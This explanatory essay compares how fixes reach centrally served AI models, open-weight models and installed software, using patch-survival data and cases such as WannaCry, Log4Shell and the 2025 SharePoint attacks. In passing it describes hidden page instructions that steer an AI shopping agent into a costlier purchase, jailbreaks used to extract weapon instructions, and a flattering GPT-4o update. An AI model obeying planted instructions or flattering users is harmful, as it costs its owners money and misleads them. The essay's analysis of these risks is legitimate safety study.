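# Fixing flaws after release in centrally served AI models and in installed software

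## What is being compared, and what does it have to do with AI risk?

Software makers and AI companies both release systems with flaws and fix many of them after release. A flaw is any property of a system that lets it do harm its makers did not intend, whether or not anyone has found it. A patch is a change meant to remove a flaw from a system already in use. How soon a patch takes effect depends on who holds the copies. The owner of a laptop or server has to install patches for the programs on it, and many owners do so late or never. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can change it for every user with a single update. If the company has published the model's weights (the trained numbers that determine its behaviour), it cannot change the copies that other people have downloaded.

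In computer security, determined attackers keep finding ways into systems that their builders thought were safe. Some writers take this record as a forecast of how hard AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as their developers and users intend, will be. One reply is that some of these attacks succeeded because nobody had installed an existing patch. Users don't have to install patches for a model that runs on its provider's servers, so the record may make the prospects for AI look worse than they are. The strength of this reply depends on how many security failures come from uninstalled patches, and on whether a patch can remove an AI model's flaws at all.

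### The argument from computer security

Forecasting from a reference class means picking past cases that resemble a new one and expecting the new case to go roughly as they did. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, gave reasons for putting alignment in the same class as computer security. He presented them in two fictional dialogues between Amber, a philanthropist, and Coral, a security professional.

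MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017) explains why keeping attackers out differs from ordinary debugging. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input, or about 8,000 bits, has 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, which is roughly 10²⁴⁰⁰. Suppose that 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the program misbehave. A random input then has about one chance in 10²³⁰⁰ of being bad, and a machine that received a billion random inputs a second would not receive a bad one before the end of the universe. But an attacker who understands the program works out which inputs would break it and sends one. A program can therefore run for years without trouble and fail on the first day someone attacks it.

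Amber takes this to mean that the programmer must outwit a cleverer opponent. Coral calls that almost right, but in her view the underlying issue is optimization, meaning any systematic process that selects for particular outcomes and so pushes a system into states its designers never imagined. A human attacker is one example. In the follow-up dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, she suggests that the same caution may be needed for any complex system under strong optimization pressure, external or internal. This extends the argument from security to AI, because a capable AI system searches for ways to reach its goals, and that search could turn up the rare plan that defeats its safeguards, even without an outside attacker.

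Coral's advice on how to build such systems distinguishes blocking an attack from removing an assumption. A programmer who fears that someone will steal the password file may encrypt it and hide the key elsewhere on the machine. The machine can still decrypt the file, so an attacker may be able to make it do so. A better design stores only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled value from which nobody can practically recover the original, so the system no longer depends on keeping the file secret. Yudkowsky steps out of the dialogue to apply this to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI with broad human-level abilities. Someone had told him that an AGI was unlikely to improve itself dangerously fast while its operators slept. He answered that the design should not depend on such a guess, and that the system should measure its own improvement and suspend itself past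 a set limit until a programmer has checked it.

*AI safety mindset*, a wiki entry by Yudkowsky, adds a rule familiar to cryptographers, that anyone can devise an algorithm they cannot break themselves, but it is hard to devise one that nobody else can break. In the second dialogue, Coral tells Amber that a novel project that takes security seriously should expect to need at least two more years or 50% more development time, whichever is less, than an otherwise identical project that does not. She calls even this a very optimistic lower bound. Teams that skip the security work can still ship a product, because ordinary testing catches the bugs that ordinary users run into, but other people then find the remaining holes before the team does.

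Yudkowsky's dialogues argue mostly from the structure of the problem, while elspood's *Security Mindset*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues more directly from the record of computer security. The pseudonymous author has attacked and defended computer systems for a living since September 2000, and guesses that at most a few non-trivial programs could go a year under a million-dollar bug bounty (a reward for reporting flaws) without a payout. Security professionals have decades of experience and dozens of well-studied classes of flaw to learn from, and they still cannot produce secure software. The author estimates that alignment is several orders of magnitude harder, so nobody should expect it to go well by default.

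The post also describes an organisation that hired elspood every year to test its website. Each test found the same cross-site scripting flaw, which lets an attacker plant code on a page that then runs in other visitors' browsers. After each report the developers wrote a filter against the particular attack in it, and the next year elspood used a different one. The proper repair was to encode the site's output so that browsers would display planted code as text instead of running it. The software industry needed many examples before most developers understood this, and *Security Mindset* warns that alignment researchers will probably not get so many, since the first real failure of a very powerful system could be the last. Security failures also did little lasting damage to companies' market value. The retailer TJX suffered one of the largest data breaches in history and paid millions of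 dollars in fines, but its share price soon recovered.

Yudkowsky returned to the comparison in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with MIRI's president, Nate Soares. The book likens aligning a superhuman AI to safety engineering for space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security. According to Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, the point of the comparison with computer security is that defences must hold in every odd case an intelligent adversary might exploit, and the adversary could be the AI itself. Kraus doubts that historical analogies can settle the matter for a technology without clear precedent. The book's online *Resources for Chapter 10* discusses how informative such comparisons are.

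### The life of a flaw

In the history of computer security, some flaws have caused harm because nobody had found them, some because the fix was wrong, and some because a good fix never reached the machine that needed it. The buffer overflow, Amber's example of a far-fetched danger, is a convenient flaw to follow from beginning to end.

A programmer sets aside a fixed amount of memory, called a buffer, for incoming text but forgets to check that the text fits. Once the program ships, an attacker can exploit this flaw by sending text that is too long. The excess overwrites neighbouring memory, including the address of the code the program should return to, replacing that address with one the attacker chose. The program then jumps to the new address and runs code that does what the attacker wants.

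Years may pass before anyone finds the flaw. The maker may find it, an outside researcher may report it, or an attacker may find it and keep quiet. If attackers exploit a flaw before its maker has a patch, the flaw is called a zero-day, because the maker has had no days to prepare.

The maker then has to write a fix. For ordinary software this often means changing a few lines of code, according to *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026), which compares software with large language models. A small change can still miss part of the problem. *P2Patch* (2026), a study of automated repair, found gaps that official fixes for publicly catalogued flaws had left open, and some were still in the code in August 2026. The study notes that an attacker cannot always reach such a gap. The organisation with the scripting flaw also failed at this stage, because none of the fixes its developers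 put into use removed the flaw.

A fix in the maker's source code protects users only once it is released. In antisamy, a project that *P2Patch* examined, one change left a gap and another closed it 13 days later, but two releases still went out with the gap in them. After a fix is released, the flaw persists until owners have installed the fix on every copy. *Advanced Vulnerability Scanning for Open Source Software* (2026), a paper on flaws in the widely used logging library Log4j, notes that each organisation must keep its own versions up to date and that many delay because they have too few developers. They may also have to update other programs that contain the faulty version as a component.

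The exposure window is the time during which somebody can exploit the flaw. For all copies taken together, and counting from release, it is a sum:

exposure window = time to detect the flaw + time to make a working fix + time to get the fix to every copy

An invented example shows why it helps to keep the terms separate. Suppose a flaw goes unnoticed for 400 days, the maker takes 20 days to write a fix, and the slowest owner takes another 600 days to install it. The window is 1,020 days. If the maker could change every copy at once, the window would shrink to 420 days. Now suppose detection takes 1,000 days, the fix still takes 20, and installation takes 30. Instant delivery would then only cut the window from 1,050 days to 1,020. The reply about uninstalled patches concerns the installation term, so its strength depends on how large that term is compared with the other two.

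Some days in the window are more dangerous than others, however. A flaw that nobody knows about does little harm on most days. Once it is public, any attacker can look for copies that still have it, and according to the Log4j paper, exploiting a published flaw is often quicker than patching it. A long delay in installing the fix may therefore do more damage than an equally long delay in detecting the flaw.

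### Who can change a copy

The last term of the sum varies most with how a system is deployed. Installed software runs on machines that its maker does not control, and all those copies together form its installed base. The maker can offer a patch, but the machine's owner or administrator decides whether to install it. Makers have some influence over that decision, since they can distribute patches through app stores and automatic updaters, show intrusive warnings, or make a program refuse to run until it is updated. In other cases nobody knows whom to ask. *Cybersecurity and AI* mentions that the US cyber agency CISA often needs a subpoena to identify the owner of a vulnerable infrastructure system.

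A centrally served model runs on its provider's servers, or on a partner's, and people use it through an app or a programming interface (API). Examples include OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini 3. Users send requests and get answers but never hold a copy of the model. The provider controls changes to the model and, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), can roll out a fix universally. The provider can also act without changing the model. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), a developer can update the safety filters around the model, monitor how people use it, cut off a customer's access, or shut the whole system down.

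Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or Alibaba's Qwen 3, but the developer cannot change the downloaded copies. The developer may publish an improved version, but users who run the model offline may never hear of it. Other users have trained their copies further, and Zingg and colleagues warn that an update may not fit such a copy or may break the user's existing setup. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), open-weight developers also cannot monitor deployments or trace a case of misuse back to its source, and malicious users can strip out the safety features.

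Installed programs and open-weight models are both stored on other people's machines. In practice, they often differ in whether the person using the machine wants the fix.

### Whom a flaw harms

A user-harming flaw hurts whoever runs the system. The buffer overflow is one, since it lets attackers rob the company whose server has it. Zingg and colleagues give an AI example, in which a vendor hides instructions in a product page so that an AI shopping agent reading the page buys a more expensive product. The agent's owner loses the money and so has a strong reason to install a patch. Each owner who installs it also leaves attackers with one fewer target.

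A misuse flaw is one that the person running the system wants to exploit against somebody else. The usual way to exploit it is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A person might use one to obtain instructions for making a biological weapon. The victims would be members of the public who may never have used the model. The attacker would have no reason to install a patch that ended his access to the instructions, and he would need only one unpatched copy. Zingg and colleagues argue that honest users who update their copies do not reduce the danger, because they were not the targets.

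An alignment flaw is a model's tendency to act against what its developers and users intend, without an outside attacker causing it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites a mild case with some harmful effects. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

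The incentive to patch is harder to predict when users may like the flaw. A firm whose AI agent ignores instructions will presumably want a fix as soon as it notices. A person who enjoys a model's flattery may not notice anything wrong, and may even prefer the flawed version. Users who preferred the flattering version of GPT-4o could not keep it in service, because OpenAI held the model and could withdraw the update. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b has more than three million downloads a month from the model-hosting site Hugging Face. If it turned out to have a similar tendency, each person with a copy would decide whether to replace it.

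## How long do known flaws survive in installed software?

Many owners take weeks to install a patch for a flaw that attackers are already using, and some never install it. The largest measurements of this delay cover flaws in the known exploited vulnerabilities catalogue (KEV), which CISA has kept since 2021 to list software flaws with evidence of real attacks. Owners have more reason to patch these flaws than almost any others, and they patch them sooner. Help Net Security's *Critical vulnerabilities take 4.5 months on average to remediate* reports 2023 figures from the ratings company Bitsight, in which the median KEV flaw took 174 days to resolve and the median flaw outside the catalogue took 621. The delays measured for KEV flaws are therefore close to the shortest that installed software achieves.

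### What Verizon counted

The telecommunications company Verizon collects data on security incidents from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, forensic firms and insurers. Its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches between 1 November 2024 and 31 October 2025, where a breach means that somebody unauthorised definitely obtained data. The report includes only breaches that the contributors happened to see, so they aren't a random sample of all breaches.

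The patching figures come from a separate set of data, collected by programs that scan the machines of more than 13,000 organisations for known flaws. Verizon's researchers took every KEV flaw that these scanners had found in an organisation by the end of 2025, however old, and checked how many of the affected copies the organisation had patched. Organisations had patched every copy in 26% of cases, down from 38% a year earlier, and none in 16%, up from 12%. In the remaining 58%, they had patched only some copies.

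An organisation that patches 499 of its 500 affected machines falls into the same middle group as one that patches a single machine, so the 26% does not mean that three quarters of all copies were still vulnerable. Such a strict measure is reasonable because an attacker may need only one machine to get into a network.

Verizon also measured how long organisations took to patch the last copy of a flaw after it was detected. The median rose from 32 days to 43. This may be partly due to a heavier workload, since the median number of KEV flaws an organisation had to patch rose from 11 to 16.

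Attackers got in by exploiting a software flaw in 31% of breaches, up from 20% the year before, making this the most common way in for the first time. The percentage excludes breaches that began with an employee's mistake or abuse of access. Stolen or guessed passwords fell from 22% to 13%, but would have fallen only to 16% without a new category for attackers who talk their victims into helping them. runZero's *Beyond bugs* (2026), a commentary by a former CISA section chief, points out that a company that patched everything would still be open to the methods behind the other 69% of breaches.

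Uninstalled patches clearly contribute to many breaches, but Verizon's data can't show exactly what share prompt patching would have prevented. The 31% figure overstates that share by including attacks on flaws that had no patch yet. It also misses some relevant breaches, because Verizon's researchers counted only the first step they could identify in each one. If an attacker enters with a stolen password and then uses an old flaw to take over other machines, the breach is counted under passwords.

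### Reading a survival curve

A survival curve starts every affected copy at day 0 and plots the share still unpatched on each later day. Medical researchers use the same kind of curve to plot how many patients are alive at each point after a diagnosis. A steep early drop means that most owners patch quickly, and a flat stretch at the end means that hardly anyone is patching the remaining copies. The curve avoids a problem with year-end counts, which mix flaws that scanners found in January with flaws they found in December, which owners have had little time to patch.

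Verizon took its curve from the security company Qualys, whose customers' scanners produced more than a billion records over four years. The details are in an appendix to Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026). An instance is one flaw on one machine, so a laptop with three KEV flaws counts as three instances. Day 0 is the day CISA added the flaw to the catalogue. In the year to October 2025, 35% of instances were still open on day 28 and 9% on day 364.

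Applied to 1,000 affected copies of a program, the percentages for the last two years give these numbers:

| Days after the KEV listing | Still unpatched, 2024 | Still unpatched, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 600 | 681 |
| 28 | 270 | 350 |
| 91 | 146 | 206 |
| 182 | 92 | 134 |
| 364 | 51 | 90 |

In the 2025 column, owners have patched about 121 of the 1,000 copies before CISA lists the flaw, and about 858 remain open at the end of the day it is listed (day 0). Owners patch 331 copies between day 7 and day 28, or nearly 16 a day. Between day 182 and day 364 they patch only 44, or about one every four days.

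The few copies that stay unpatched longest account for much of the total exposure. Exposure can be measured in copy-days, where one copy-day is one copy left unpatched for one day, and the total is the area under the curve. Joining the 2025 points with straight lines gives roughly 70,000 copy-days over the year, or 70 days for the average copy. About half of them come after day 91, when only a fifth of the copies are still unpatched. Faster patching in the first week would therefore remove a fairly small part of the year's exposure if the same copies were still neglected.

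By day 280 of the 2025 curve, the share still open had fallen to 9.7%, and over the next 84 days it fell only to 9.0%. That remainder came to about 47 million instances among Qualys' customers. The true remainder may be somewhat larger. Qualys notes that flaws CISA listed late in the year were observed for less time, which can make the end of the curve look better than it should. Scanners also miss machines that nobody has connected them to.

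The figures have not steadily improved or worsened over the four years. Those for 2025 are worse than those for 2024 at every point. They are also worse than the 2022 figures at day 7, when 68.1% of instances were still open in 2025 and 61.5% in 2022, but better from day 28 onwards. In 2022, when CISA had only just started the catalogue and organisations were still learning to use it, 18% of instances stayed open for a year.

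### Nine days or 43

Qualys also reports a median of nine days from detection to patching, compared with 43 days in Verizon's report, but the two medians measure different things. Qualys measured how long each single instance of a flaw stayed open and took the median. Verizon measured how long a company took to patch every copy of a flaw, found the median for each company, and then took the median of those.

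Suppose a company has 100 laptops with the same flaw. It patches 50 of them within nine days, another 49 over the next month, and the last one on day 43. The median patch time is nine days, but the flaw survived in the company for 43. The Qualys figure also gives more weight to large companies, because a firm with 100,000 machines contributes far more instances than a firm with 50, while Verizon's figure counts each company once.

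The nine-day median also leaves out every instance that was still unpatched at the end of the study. If owners patched half of all instances in nine days and never patched the rest, the median would still be nine days. This makes it a poor guide to how long flaws survive. The median was nine days in both 2024 and 2025, while the share of instances patched by the end of observation fell from 96.4% to 91.1%. The average time to patch fell from 32.0 days to 23.6, but some of that drop may be because more of the slowest cases were left out.

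The measured length of exposure also depends on when counting starts. A flaw in WinRAR, a file-compression program for Windows, became public in August 2023, and Qualys found that the average organisation then took 137 days to patch it. But attackers had a working exploit 110 days before the flaw became public, so the average exposure window was 247 days. Even if WinRAR's maker could have updated every copy on the day of disclosure, the first 110 days would have remained. About 15% of affected systems were still unpatched a year later.

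Qualys sells tools for finding and patching flaws, so its interpretation of the figures should be treated with care. Its researchers attribute the setback of 2025 to the number of instances, which rose by 78% in a year and nearly eightfold over four years, and conclude that patching by hand has reached its limit. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, argues that no gradual increase in staff or tools will close the gap and recommends automated patching of the sort that his employer, Qualys, offers. In each of the four years, 58% to 63% of instances were still open a week after detection. Verizon's researchers suggest, half in jest, that this may be a "speed of light" for patching. But a rate that stayed about the same for four years under similar working practices isn't necessarily a limit, and part of the growth in volume came from a longer catalogue and more customers.

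Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) sorts KEV flaws by type of product and finds that more than half of affected machines were unpatched in nearly every category. Development tools were the worst, followed by software for running virtual machines and software for managing computers remotely. Tenable, which also sells security tools, averaged within each category, so a seldom-used product could count as much as a common one. That is probably one reason its figures are so much worse than those from Qualys. All of these companies find a tail, but their estimates of its size differ a good deal.

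### What attackers do with the copies that remain

A tail of 9% sounds small, but it can leave most organisations exposed. Suppose that each affected copy has a 9% chance of being unpatched after a year, independently of the others. The chance that an organisation with n copies has at least one open is then

1 − 0.91ⁿ

This comes to 61% for ten copies and 99% for fifty. In practice, unpatched copies cluster in badly run networks, so the true percentages are lower. Still, the calculation helps explain how owners can patch nine tenths of all copies while so few organisations patch all of their own.

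Attackers keep using old flaws. In February 2026 the KEV catalogue held 1,526 flaws, and one of Verizon's research partners had detected attacks on 991 of them during the previous 12 months. Nearly half of these belonged to a group that attackers used on 96% of days on average. Only 20% of the flaws in that group had entered the public register of vulnerabilities in 2024 or 2025, and organisations had had about two years' notice of the rest.

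Attackers stop using other flaws. Verizon's researchers used six years of records on about 1,000 flaws to estimate how likely attackers were to return to a flaw within the next 30 days. The probability roughly halved after 30 days without an attack, halved again at 90 days, and halved once more at around nine months. After a year it was about the same as for a flaw with no record of attacks. An owner with too many patches to install can therefore reasonably put the recently attacked flaws first. The researchers caution that this pattern may depend on the effort attackers need to write and maintain their tools. AI systems that do this work for them could bring old flaws back into use.

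AI may also give owners more patches to install. Schneier, in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, writes that Mozilla used Anthropic's Mythos model to find 271 flaws in its Firefox browser and has since fixed them all. He expects much more frequent updates for every app and device, but he also expects many flaws to remain, because some systems can't be patched and the owners of others won't install the patches. Verizon's breach data stop in October 2025, before Mythos existed, so they show how owners handled fewer patches than they are likely to face now.

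### Why owners leave copies unpatched

Some owners don't know that they have the software. For example, an employee may set up a server for a project and leave it running after the project ends. Qualys lists copies on forgotten servers, remote laptops and equipment that staff installed without telling the IT department among those that take four or five times as long to patch as the typical copy. In other cases, the security team knows about the machine but can't find out which department is responsible for it.

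Owners who know about a flaw may still have good reasons to delay patching it. A patch can break a program that a business depends on, and installing it may mean switching off a production line or a payment system. Large organisations therefore test updates first and install them during scheduled maintenance. The security technologist Bruce Schneier writes in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* that the risk of breaking things is too great for these organisations to skip testing. A bank that takes three weeks to install a patch may be weighing the risks sensibly, since an outage would certainly cost it money, while the flaw might not be attacked in that time.

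The flaw may also be in a library, a ready-made piece of code for a common job that programmers build into their products. Libraries use other libraries, and when one of them turns out to have a flaw, the maker of each product that contains it has to issue an update before customers can install a fix. A hospital that buys a scheduling system has no list of the libraries inside it unless the seller supplies one.

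Some devices have no practical way to receive a patch. Schneier cites internet-connected cameras, refrigerators and cars, and the equipment that controls power grids, refineries and chemical plants. Much of this software has no dedicated security team, and some was not designed to be updated. Owners can disconnect or replace the device, but a plant manager is unlikely to replace a working controller because of a flaw that has caused no trouble so far.

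Software makers eventually stop patching old versions so they can concentrate on new ones. A hospital scanner or a factory machine may last 20 years, far longer than its original operating system is supported. If the machine's control program doesn't run on a newer system, the owner has to choose between an unsupported computer and a very expensive replacement.

The last reason is that an attack often harms someone other than the device's owner. A hijacked camera can help flood a stranger's website with traffic while still working normally for the person who bought it. The owner would have to buy a new camera or spend an evening updating the old one, and somebody else would benefit. Economists call this kind of harm to others an externality. Some flaws in ordinary software therefore resemble misuse flaws, since the person who could install the patch has little reason to, although he doesn't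 want the attack to succeed.

### WannaCry

On 14 March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files across a network. A month later a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, a tool for exploiting this flaw, which the group had taken from the US National Security Agency. On 12 May, 59 days after the patch, WannaCry began to spread. It was a worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next without anyone opening a file. WannaCry used EternalBlue to enter a computer, encrypted its files and demanded $300 in bitcoin to unlock them, while searching for other computers with the same flaw.

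Europol, the European police agency, estimated that the WannaCry worm reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries within days. Its spread slowed only because Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, registered a web address he had found in its code. The worm tried to contact this address before doing anything else and shut down if it got an answer.

The worm disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England, and the National Audit Office later estimated that the health service had cancelled about 19,000 appointments. The health service's central IT body had told hospitals to install the patch in both March and April. Most of the infected machines ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so lack of support was not the main problem. It did affect some owners of Windows XP, which had lost general support in 2014. Microsoft released a free XP patch after the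 outbreak began, which was an unusual step. Much of the harm fell on patients, who had no say in when a hospital updated its computers.

The owners of most of the machines that WannaCry infected therefore had almost two months to install a patch. More recent owners would not have been much better prepared. On the 2025 survival curve, between 21% and 35% of instances were still unfixed 59 days after CISA listed the flaw.

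The flaw persisted after the outbreak. In August 2018 a variant of WannaCry halted production at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, which had connected a new machine to its network without checking it for malicious software. In May 2019, more than two years after the patch, the news site TechCrunch reported that the device search engine Shodan still showed about 1.7 million vulnerable systems connected directly to the internet. That count excluded computers inside company networks, which Shodan can't scan.

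### Log4Shell

Log4j is a free library that Java programs use to record events, such as failed logins. In November 2021 a researcher at the Chinese company Alibaba reported a flaw in it to the Apache Software Foundation, whose volunteers maintain the library. Log4j treated certain text as commands to fetch something from another computer. If an attacker typed such a command into a login box or a chat window and the program recorded it, Log4j would contact the attacker's server and could load and run code from it. The flaw, known as Log4Shell, became public on 9 December. Apache released a fix within a day or so, but it was incomplete. Apache released another version on 13 December and more before the end of the month, so people who had installed the first fix had to update again.

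Delivering the fix was harder than for the Windows flaw because Log4j was so often a component of other software. A week after the disclosure, engineers at Google counted more than 35,000 packages that depended on a vulnerable version. That was over 8% of the packages in Maven Central, the main public store of Java code. In more than 80% of them, Log4j was at least two layers down, as a component of a component. Each layer might need its own update before the product at the top was safe. One US government department told the Cyber Safety Review Board, an official panel that investigated the flaw, that it had spent 33,000 hours responding. In July 2022 the board called the flaw "endemic" and predicted that vulnerable copies would remain in use for a decade or longer.

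Two years after the Log4Shell flaw was disclosed, the security company Veracode examined about 38,000 applications that contained Log4j, at nearly 3,900 organisations. It found a version with the flaw in 2.8% of them. Another 32% used an older line of Log4j that doesn't have this flaw but has several others. Apache had stopped patching that line in 2015. These organisations were all paying a company to check their code, so vulnerable copies were probably more common among organisations that weren't.

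## What changed when ordinary software moved to automatic updates and hosting?

Many software makers no longer rely on owners to install patches. Some programs, now including most web browsers, update themselves. Others, such as webmail, are hosted, which means they run on the maker's servers and customers use them over the internet. A company that hosts a program can fix it for every customer at once, as the provider of a centrally served AI model can. Because ordinary software has used all three ways of distributing fixes, its history gives some idea of how much time central distribution saves and what new risks it creates.

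### Four browsers after three weeks

In 2009 the main browsers handled updates very differently. Duebendorfer and Frei (2009), in *Why Silent Updates Boost Security*, compared four of them. A browser reports its name and version number to each website it visits, so the researchers could read the versions in the anonymised logs of Google's web servers. For three weeks after each release, they counted each browser once a day and calculated the share of that day's users who had the newest version. They compared versions only within one major version, such as Firefox 3, because moving to the next major version is a bigger step for users. They left out Internet Explorer because it reported only its major version.

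The table gives the result for each browser's most successful recent release.

| Browser | How users got an update | Share with the new version on day 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | The browser installed it in the background | 97% |
| Firefox | The browser downloaded it and asked the user to accept | 85% |
| Safari | Apple's general updater offered it and the user started the installation | 53% |
| Opera | The user downloaded the browser again and reinstalled it | 24% |

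Chrome checked for updates every five hours, and users could not turn this off. Opera users had to click through about ten dialog boxes to install an update. Two newer Safari releases reached at most 33% of users because they ran only on Macs with a recent version of the operating system. New versions of Firefox spread faster than new versions of Chrome for the first five days, probably because Firefox asked users to restart the browser immediately. Chrome installed the new version silently and kept running the old one until the user next restarted the browser.

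After an earlier study, people who avoided updates wrote to the researchers to say that updates interrupted their work, sometimes broke things, and changed screens they were used to. Silent updates avoid the interruptions but also take away the user's chance to refuse a change.

Duebendorfer worked for Google, and Dark Reading's *Google Chrome Update Scheme Beats Firefox, Safari, Opera* raised the question of bias. But the count was simple, and a small error could not explain the gap between Chrome's 97% and Opera's 24%. A more serious weakness is that people choose their browsers, so Opera's users may have differed from Chrome's in ways that affected how often they updated.

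### Copies that nobody opens

In *The Attack of the Clones* (2015), Nappa, Johnson and colleagues followed 1,593 flaws in ten programs, using five years of records from 8.4 million Windows computers running products from the security company Symantec. Several of the programs switched to silent updates during those years, so the researchers could compare versions of the same program with and without them.

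On average, half of the vulnerable machines had the fix after 27 days with silent updates and after 41 days with manual ones. For Adobe's Flash Player, it took 107 days with silent updates and 158 with manual ones. This is a smaller improvement than the browser study might suggest. Who owned the machine seems to have mattered more than how it was updated. Security analysts, identified by the specialist programs on their machines, took 18 days, while users in general took 45, though the sample included only 369 analysts.

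Chrome's patches spread faster than those of the other nine programs but still took 246 days to reach 90% of vulnerable machines and 447 days to reach 95%. Duebendorfer and Frei's figure of 97% after three weeks is higher mainly because it came from web traffic, where a browser shows up only when somebody uses it. Symantec's records also covered copies that sat unopened on a disk.

An old copy of a program can be dangerous even if nobody opens it. Nappa and colleagues demonstrated this on a machine with both a patched and an old version of Adobe Reader. They wrote a harmless-looking Firefox add-on that replaced a file in the patched version with the same file from the old one, then exploited a buffer overflow that the patch had removed. Automatic updaters also tend to update only their own program. Eighty of the flaws were in code that two programs shared, and the patches for the two programs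 came out a median of 11 days apart. An attacker could study the first patch to learn how to attack the program that was still unpatched.

Automatic updates can make a large difference where few owners had been installing patches themselves. Nappa and colleagues cite an earlier study of 300 million Windows Update users, in which 90% had every previous patch and about 80% received a new patch within a day. Before Microsoft turned on automatic updates by default, fewer than 5% of users had every previous patch. The study did not cover machines with automatic updates turned off, which are common in company networks.

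Hosting goes further than automatic updates, since customers have no copies of the program to keep up to date. Duebendorfer and Frei noted that most web applications didn't show users a version number, because users had no reason to care.

### The SharePoint attacks of July 2025

Organisations that use Microsoft's SharePoint to store and share documents can run SharePoint Server on their own machines or use SharePoint Online, which Microsoft hosts. In July 2025 attackers broke into many of the self-managed servers, but the hosted service was unaffected.

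The attack began as a demonstration in May 2025, when a contestant at Pwn2Own, a hacking competition in Berlin, broke into SharePoint by combining two flaws. One let an outsider skip the login by forging part of a web request, and the other let them run commands on the server. Microsoft prepared patches for its regular monthly release on 8 July. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025), attackers may have been trying to use the flaws by 7 July. SC Media's *Microsoft SharePoint compromise pinned on potential leak* reports that Dustin Childs of the security company Trend Micro suspected a leak from a programme that gives security companies details of Microsoft's patches two weeks early.

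The 8 July patches did not work properly. According to heise online's *Gaps in Microsoft SharePoint*, Microsoft had tried to filter out malicious web addresses, but one extra slash in the address got past the filter. The developers whose website elspood tested every year had made the same kind of mistake. Pearson (2025), in *Microsoft knew of SharePoint security flaw but failed to effectively patch it*, reports that a Microsoft spokesperson later confirmed that the first fix had failed.

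On 18 July the Dutch company Eye Security noticed large-scale attacks on SharePoint servers. It scanned more than 8,000 of them and found dozens that attackers had broken into, in one wave that day and another the next. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that the victims included US federal and state agencies, universities and energy companies. Microsoft saw one group use the flaws to install ransomware, starting on 18 July.

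Microsoft released a second set of patches on 20 July for two of the three supported versions of SharePoint Server. The patch for the oldest version, SharePoint Server 2016, followed on 21 July, according to Microsoft's *Customer guidance for SharePoint vulnerability CVE-2025-53770* (2025). CISA gave US federal agencies one day to install the new patches.

Even the second patch did not necessarily lock the attackers out, because they had stolen the servers' machine keys. A SharePoint page sends the user's browser a block of data about the state of the page, and the browser returns it with the next request. The server signs this data with its secret machine key so that it can detect tampering. Anyone who has the key can sign their own block, and the server will accept it and may run code hidden in it. In Computer Weekly's *Patch ToolShell SharePoint zero-day immediately, says Microsoft*, Benjamin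 Harris of the security company watchTowr warned that organisations could remain vulnerable after patching, because the patch didn't change the keys. He did not cite a case in which somebody had used stolen keys on a patched server. Microsoft told customers to install the patch, replace the keys and restart the web server software.

### Why the hosted version escaped

Practical 365's *ToolShell SharePoint Exploit* (2025) points out that Microsoft has not said whether patching or something else protected SharePoint Online. Microsoft may have fixed the hosted version earlier and better. The hosted version may never have contained the flaws, since its code has diverged from that of the server product. Or Microsoft may have blocked the malicious requests before they reached SharePoint. Only the first explanation would show that central patching closed a flaw sooner. The third would still be an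 advantage of hosting, since one company was watching the traffic for all its customers.

In this case too, most of the delay was in making a working fix. An administrator who installed every patch on the day it came out was still exposed from 8 July to 20 July. Even if Microsoft had put the first patch on every server instantly, attackers could still have got in by adding a slash. Delivery became the main problem only after 20 July, when each customer had to install another patch, replace the keys and look for intruders.

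Attacks in 2026 give better evidence about patch delivery. Microsoft released patches for a new group of SharePoint flaws on 14 July. On 20 July somebody published code that exploits one of them, and within hours attackers were using it to steal machine keys, as Help Net Security's *Another SharePoint RCE exploited* (2026) reports. A working patch already existed, so the attacks could succeed only where owners had not installed it. The article also cites a survey by the internet-scanning company Censys, which found that almost all the SharePoint servers reachable from the internet belonged to the hosted service. Only about 1,500 machines ran the self-managed editions that the attackers were targeting.

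The interval between patch and exploitation was longer for another SharePoint flaw, which Microsoft patched on 11 August 2026. In September, The Hacker News' *SharePoint Flaw Initially Listed as Spoofing by Microsoft Enables Authenticated RCE* (2026) reported no known attacks on it. eSecurity Planet's *SharePoint CVE-2026-65660 Exploited as CISA Deadline Hits* (2026) reported that attackers were exploiting it by 28 September, 48 days after the patch. On the survival curve for known exploited flaws, more than a fifth of copies are still unpatched after 48 days.

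Administrators of self-managed servers also have to get the details right. *US cyber agency warns over forgotten SharePoint flaw* (Scroxton, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Microsoft accidentally left a SharePoint flaw out of the monthly bulletin that tells customers what it has patched, and that attackers were exploiting the flaw by early July. According to IDM's *New SharePoint Exploits Prompt US Government Warning* (2026), CISA advised server owners to remove any key-stealing programs before replacing their keys, because attackers could otherwise steal the new ones. A hosting company has to do this work too, but only once, and its staff know the product.

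### A faulty update on 8.5 million machines

Dumitraș (2015) describes a conflict between the security and the reliability of updates. Releasing an update quickly leaves attackers less time to exploit a flaw, but it also leaves less time to discover that the update breaks something. The best-known example is the faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike released on 19 July 2024.

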